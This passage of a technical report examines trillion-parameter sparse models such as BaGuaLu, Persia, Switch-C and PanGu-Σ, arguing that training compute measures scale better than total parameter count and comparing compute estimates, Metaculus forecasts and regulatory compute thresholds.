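The only published training curve is for the model with 1.93 trillion parameters and covers 500 steps, which the team ran on half of the machine for budget reasons. Switch-C, for comparison, trained for 500,000 steps. A 500-step curve can show that the software calculates and applies updates correctly, but not what a model would eventually learn. Ma, He and Qiu show no curve for 174 trillion parameters and write only that their system has the "capability" to train such a model.

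Ma, Zhai and colleagues write in the Chinese abstract of *Challenges and Measures for Efficient Training of Trillion-Parameter Pre-Trained Models* that they trained a model with 174 trillion parameters, but in the English abstract they write only that they "proposed" one. Ding and Xiao list BaGuaLu in their table as a model of 14.5 trillion parameters, "able to train up to 174T", but write elsewhere in the same report that the team trained the 174-trillion-parameter model.

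### The comparison with the brain

Ma, He and Qiu compared their model's 174 trillion parameters with the number of synapses (connections between neurons) in a human brain. The South China Morning Post's *China supercomputer achieves global first with ‘brain-scale’ AI model* went further and called the model "as sophisticated as a human brain".

The numerical comparison between 174 trillion parameters and the synapses in a human brain is reasonable. Common estimates run from about 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, so 174 trillion is towards the lower end. Synapses and parameters are also loosely analogous, because both affect how strongly one signal influences another and both change with learning. But a synapse is a living structure whose behaviour varies over time, and one fixed number may be a poor substitute for it.

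A more serious problem is that training had barely changed the model's parameters, if at all, so they were still close to their random starting values. Even a full training run would have given each expert little data. If the router had spread GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens evenly, each expert would have processed about 3 million to adjust its 604 million parameters. The least-trained experts in PanGu-Σ averaged about 43 million tokens each, and they started as copies of a trained network. Giving each of BaGuaLu's experts that many would take about 4.1 trillion tokens.

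### Persia: a table for 781 billion IDs

Persia, a system that the Chinese video company Kuaishou developed with ETH Zürich, reached 100 trillion parameters five months before the BaGuaLu paper. Its largest model predicts whether people will click on advertisements, though by parameter count alone it would also be close to the size of a brain.

As in other recommendation models, nearly all of the Persia model's parameters are in embedding tables, which can grow with almost no extra computation. The system can use an ID to calculate where its row is stored, so a lookup takes about as long in a huge table as in a small one. Enlarging the tables also doesn't change the number of rows the system looks up or the size of the dense network.

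Lian and colleagues sped up training by handling the table and the dense network differently. Machines that train a model together can wait for one another after every step, which is slow, or work independently, which is faster but leaves some updates relying on outdated parameters. Persia's machines wait for one another when they update the dense network but not when they update the table. Not waiting does little harm because two training examples rarely need the same row at the same time, and usually fewer than five examples are awaiting their updates. Lian and colleagues also proved that the penalty from outdated parameters shrinks as individual IDs become rarer in the data.

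They measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example, such as an advertisement that a user clicked, above a randomly chosen negative one. On Kuaishou's own video data, Persia's method scored 72.63%, the same as when the machines always waited. When the machines never waited, the score was 72.16%. Lian and colleagues consider such a loss unacceptable, since even a 0.1% drop in a commercial system might cost about a million dollars in revenue.

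These are the sizes and results of three of the models they ran. The scores come from different datasets, so they do not show which model is better.

| Model | Parameters in the table | Parameters in the dense network | Data records | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo-Ad | 540 million | 12 million | 44 million | 80.47% |
| Kwai-Video | 2 trillion | 34 million | 3 billion | 72.63% |
| Criteo-Syn, largest version | 100 trillion | 12 million | 44 million, with random IDs added | Not reported |

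Lian and colleagues reached 100 trillion parameters by adding random IDs to the public Criteo advertising data, which made the table about 185,000 times as large. The dense network stayed at 12 million parameters, about one-fifteen-thousandth of GPT-3's size. At two bytes per parameter, the table needs at least 200 terabytes of memory, and the researchers spread it over 30 rented Google Cloud machines with 12 terabytes each.

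With 128 numbers per row, 100 trillion parameters make about 781 billion rows. Training updates only the rows it looks up. The original data have 26 ID fields per record, so one pass through all 44 million records could update at most 1.14 billion rows, or 0.15% of the table. The random IDs added more lookups, but even 1,000 per record would update less than 6% of the rows. The rest would keep their starting values. Longer training would not have made the added rows useful, because a random ID contains no information about what a person will click on.

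At this size, Lian and colleagues measured only throughput, the number of training examples the system processes per second. Throughput stayed stable as the table grew from 6.25 trillion to 100 trillion parameters, and was 2.6 times as high as when the machines always waited for one another. This is good evidence that the system can manage a table this large, and it confirms that a larger table hardly affects the amount of computation.

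### Do larger tables make better recommendations?

Kwai-Video, with two trillion parameters, is the largest model for which the Persia paper reports an accuracy. It was trained on seven days of real user behaviour, so its parameters were used for a real task. Lian and colleagues also cite a 12-trillion-parameter recommendation model that Facebook reported in September 2021, the largest system they knew of before their own.

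The Persia paper argues that recommendation models will continue to grow because each increase, from Google's one billion parameters in 2016 to Facebook's 12 trillion, significantly improved quality. More parameters could plausibly have this effect because a separate row for each ID lets a model learn about an individual user or video. Many systems also give rows to combinations, such as a user's location and a topic. These combinations rapidly increase the number of rows, and some capture preferences that the separate IDs miss.

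But this history does not isolate the effect of the table, because companies also changed their data and dense networks between 2016 and 2021, and either could account for some of the improvement. The Persia experiments compare training methods rather than tables of different sizes on the same data, so they do not show how much of Kwai-Video's accuracy depends on having two trillion parameters.

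## Training compute, trend lines and forecasts

Persia ranks last by training compute despite its 100 trillion parameters, and GPT-3 ranks above every trillion-parameter system with enough published detail for an estimate. The table also includes PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters that Google presented in April 2022. The estimates come from counting operations, except for M6-10T, where the figure is the maximum number of operations its chips could have performed. The last column gives the entries in the database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size and training compute of AI models.

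| System | Total parameters | Active parameters | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-3 | Epoch AI's figure (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 540 billion | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 times | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | – | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| M6-10T | 10 trillion | At least 1.2 billion | Under 5.5 × 10^22 | Under 18% | No entry |
| PanGu-Σ | 1.085 trillion | 12.6 billion | 2.5 × 10^22 | 8% | 4.7 × 10^23 |
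| Switch-C | 1.57 trillion | 1.5 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | 0.9% | 8.2 × 10^22 |
| Persia, largest version | 100 trillion | 12 million | 3 × 10^15 | 0.000001% | No entry |
| BaGuaLu, largest version | 174 trillion | 2 billion | No full run reported | – | No entry |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | 1.75 trillion | Unknown | Unknown | – | No entry |

This report estimates training compute for PaLM, GPT-3 and PanGu-Σ at six operations per active parameter per training token. PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens. The report's estimates differ greatly from Epoch AI's for two models, Switch-C and PanGu-Σ. The PanGu-Σ difference affects the ranking, because Epoch AI's figure would put that model above GPT-3.

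### Switch-C

Fedus and colleagues give 890 billion FLOP for Switch-C's forward pass on one sequence of text. With the backward pass, training takes three times as much. They state a batch size only for smaller models, which processed 2^20 tokens (about a million) per step. If Switch-C used the same batch size and T5's usual sequence length of 512 tokens, each step covered 2,048 sequences. The 500,000 steps for which Fedus and colleagues report a score then come to

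3 × 890 billion × 2,048 × 500,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, calculated 8.22 × 10^22 FLOP, about 30 times as much. They multiplied the number of chips (1,024) by the training time (27 days) and the measured speed of each chip (34.4 trillion FLOP per second). Epoch AI's entry matches their figure.

The assumed batch size probably does not cause the gap. The same assumption gives 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP for the dense T5 model with 11 billion parameters, which trained for a million steps. Patterson and colleagues' figure is 4.05 × 10^22 FLOP, so the two methods agree within 5%.

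A more likely cause is wasted computation. Each expert has a fixed capacity, and the chips perform the same operations on its empty places as on real tokens. With 2,048 experts per layer, many places may have been empty. The run that Patterson and colleagues measured may also have lasted longer than 500,000 steps.

Switch-C used about 1% as much computation as GPT-3 by the first method and 26% by the second. Patterson and colleagues put its electricity use, which does not depend on how operations are counted, at 179 megawatt-hours, compared with 1,287 for GPT-3.

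### PanGu-Σ

PanGu-Σ has 12.6 billion active parameters, and training it on 329 billion tokens took about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, excluding the earlier training of PanGu-α, whose parameters it inherited. Epoch AI's figure is 19 times as high.

The difference probably comes from an assumption about how close the chips came to their peak speed. An Ascend 910 chip can perform up to about 320 trillion FLOP per second. At a third of that speed, 512 of them would have performed 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

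But Ren and colleagues report only 329 billion tokens for those 100 days, or about 38,000 per second. At 6 × 12.6 billion FLOP per token, each chip did about 5.6 trillion useful operations per second, less than 2% of its peak. That low rate is plausible because the system had to copy experts from the host computers at every step. The estimate based on active parameters is therefore better, and it puts PanGu-Σ well below GPT-3 in training compute.

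Epoch AI prefers to estimate training compute by counting operations when a developer has published enough detail, because estimates based on hardware usually require guessing how much of the chips' capacity the training run used.

### Persia, BaGuaLu and Wu Dao 2.0

Training the largest Persia model on one pass through its 44 million records would take 6 × 12 million × 44 million ≈ 3 × 10^15 FLOP, about a hundred-millionth of GPT-3's training compute. The test at this size measured only speed, so it may not have completed even one pass. For Kwai-Video, the two-trillion-parameter model, one pass through its three billion records would take about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, a five-hundred-thousandth of GPT-3's compute.

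BaGuaLu's position on a training-compute trend line would depend on a training run that its developers never reported. At the 230 petaFLOP per second they measured with the 174-trillion-parameter model, the whole supercomputer would need about 16 days to match GPT-3's training compute. With 2 billion active parameters, the model would have to process about 26 trillion tokens in that time, nearly 90 times as many as GPT-3 did and far more than any language model of the time had used.

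Wu Dao 2.0 is not ranked because the academy published none of the figures needed to estimate its training compute. Epoch AI does list CogView, a four-billion-parameter image model from the same series, at 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP. That is slightly more than the estimate for PanGu-Σ, although CogView has less than 0.5% as many parameters.

### What sparse models did to the trend lines

Villalobos and colleagues studied the sizes of 238 notable machine learning models from the 1950s to 2022. Before 2018, parameter counts grew by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, or about 26%. If a single trend describes the years after 2018, they grew by 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, or nearly eightfold. Six years of growth at that rate from GPT-3 would have produced models with about 44,000 trillion parameters by 2026.

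The single trend fits the data poorly, explaining only 31% of the variation in model size. Villalobos and colleagues thought two groups might describe the period better. Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters grew by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, while those with more than 70 billion showed no clear growth. Few notable models fell in between. One explanation they favoured was that GPT-3 was a large jump in size, and developers who wanted to beat it then built models of at least a similar size.

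Among the largest language models, parameter counts seemed to fall over time. Villalobos and colleagues traced this to two mixture-of-experts models, Switch Transformer and GShard. GShard was a Google translation model from June 2020 with about 600 billion parameters. Both models appeared near the start of the period and were larger than most of the dense models that followed, so they tilted the fitted line downwards. When the researchers removed them, the line became flat.

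Sparse models can also exaggerate growth if they come at the end of the period measured. A line from GPT-3 in May 2020 to BaGuaLu in April 2022 would show a thousandfold increase in parameter count in under two years. PaLM, published the same month as the BaGuaLu paper, had three times as many parameters as GPT-3.

The underlying problem is that a parameter in a sparse model is used less often than one in a dense model. If Switch-C's router spreads tokens evenly, each expert parameter helps process only one token in 2,048 and is trained on only that share of the text. The rows of an embedding table are used even less, many of them only when one particular user or video appears. Charting training compute instead of parameter count largely avoids this problem.

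Villalobos and colleagues left mixture-of-experts models out of their comparison of size and training compute, and they treated an unusually large word-embedding model from before 2018 as an outlier. Our World in Data's chart *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's data, defines a model's size as its total number of adjustable weights, so a trillion parameters in a mixture-of-experts model count the same as a trillion in a dense model.

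### Forecasts of a 100-trillion-parameter model

Forecasters had also treated total parameters as a milestone. In February 2020, three months before GPT-3, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* The community's forecast reached 90%, and the question resolved as "Yes" in March 2022, nearly four years before the deadline.

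Persia and BaGuaLu are the obvious candidates for the system that resolved the forecasting question. The BaGuaLu paper appeared at about the time of the resolution, and Persia's developers had announced their result four months earlier. But at 100 trillion parameters, both were capacity tests. If either was the basis for the resolution, the forecasters were right about the parameter count, but no one had trained a useful model of that size.

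A narrower Metaculus question, *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023), followed in January 2023 with the same deadline but excluded sparse models. At one point its 35 forecasters put the chance at 28%, compared with 90% for the original question. No developer is known to have announced a dense model of that size by the end of 2025.

This is unsurprising given the computation required. At the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, a dense model with 100 trillion parameters would need 2,000 trillion tokens and about 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP. That is 2,400 times Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, whose training run was the largest in Epoch AI's database at that time.

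In August 2021 Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, told Wired that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, citing conversations with OpenAI. The claim later spread on social media through pictures that showed GPT-3 as a small dot beside an enormous circle representing GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the claim "complete bullshit" in an interview in January 2023.

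OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later without disclosing its size. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 67 times GPT-3's. A dense model with 100 trillion parameters would have taken more than eight times GPT-4's estimated compute, even if OpenAI had trained it on only the 300 billion tokens it used for GPT-3.

Some forecasting questions still use total parameters. The estimate on Metaculus' *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model trained* (2020), which covers models trained before 2030, has stood at about 1,000 trillion. Depending on what counts as "trained", another capacity test could reach that figure without models becoming more capable. The RAND Forecasting Initiative instead uses training compute in a question about whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. The answer will be based on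 developers' statements or Epoch AI's estimates.

### Sparse models since 2023

By late 2026 most large open-weight models, which anyone can download, are sparse, and several have more than a trillion parameters. They differ from the record models of 2021 mainly in how much training they receive. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about one trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly ten times GPT-3's. By the operation count above, Kimi K2 used about 1,100 times as much training compute as Switch-C, although Switch-C has about 50% more parameters.

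Huawei's later work also shows that developers no longer aim simply for the highest parameter count. Its 2025 sparse model has 718 billion parameters, a third fewer than PanGu-Σ. According to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), the researchers used a simulator to choose this configuration, predicting how efficiently different designs would run on their chips. They trained the model on thousands of Ascend chips, compared with 512 for PanGu-Σ.

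Some developers now give both the total and active parameter counts in a model's name. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. Anyone can estimate its training compute from the active count and the number of training tokens.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published parameter counts for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch AI's database lists no training compute for these models. Outsiders have tried to infer the sizes of closed models from how many obscure facts the models can recall. Some of these estimates reach several trillion parameters, but they are disputed.

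### Compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act uses a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls compute a useful proxy for capability, because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks. A developer can also calculate compute from the training plan, before the model is ready to test.

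A threshold based on total parameters would have worked badly for the systems in the table. A one-trillion-parameter threshold would have covered Persia, whose embedding table consisted mostly of untrained rows, but not PaLM, which used about 800 million times as much training compute. All the systems with a compute estimate fall below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and PaLM comes closest, at a quarter of it.

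A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training budgets grow. According to Epoch AI, developers trained two models with more than 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and released over 40 in 2023. In May 2025, it projected that the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP would rise from about 30 at the start of 2027 to more than 200 by 2030. Regulators would then have to supervise many more models or raise the threshold.

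### Limits of compute as a measure

Training compute measures an input, so it doesn't reflect improvements in algorithms and data, such as the better balance of model size and training text that let Chinchilla outperform Gopher. It also doesn't reflect the benefit of inactive parameters, so ranking by compute alone somewhat understates Switch-C and PanGu-Σ.

Most published figures also cover only the final training run. Patterson and colleagues point out that developers often need many attempts to get the setup right, and that papers rarely, if ever, report totals that include all of them. The figures also omit the computation needed to run the model after training, which for most companies takes more energy than training does.

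Estimates by outsiders can be far off. Patterson and colleagues found that an earlier estimate of the emissions from one of Google's automated searches for better model designs was 88 times too high. The outside researchers had not known that Google ran the search on small test versions of the task, or how efficient its data centres were. Many models have no estimate at all. Of the about 70 notable models from 2023 that Epoch AI counted in its 2025 study, only 44 had a known training compute figure.
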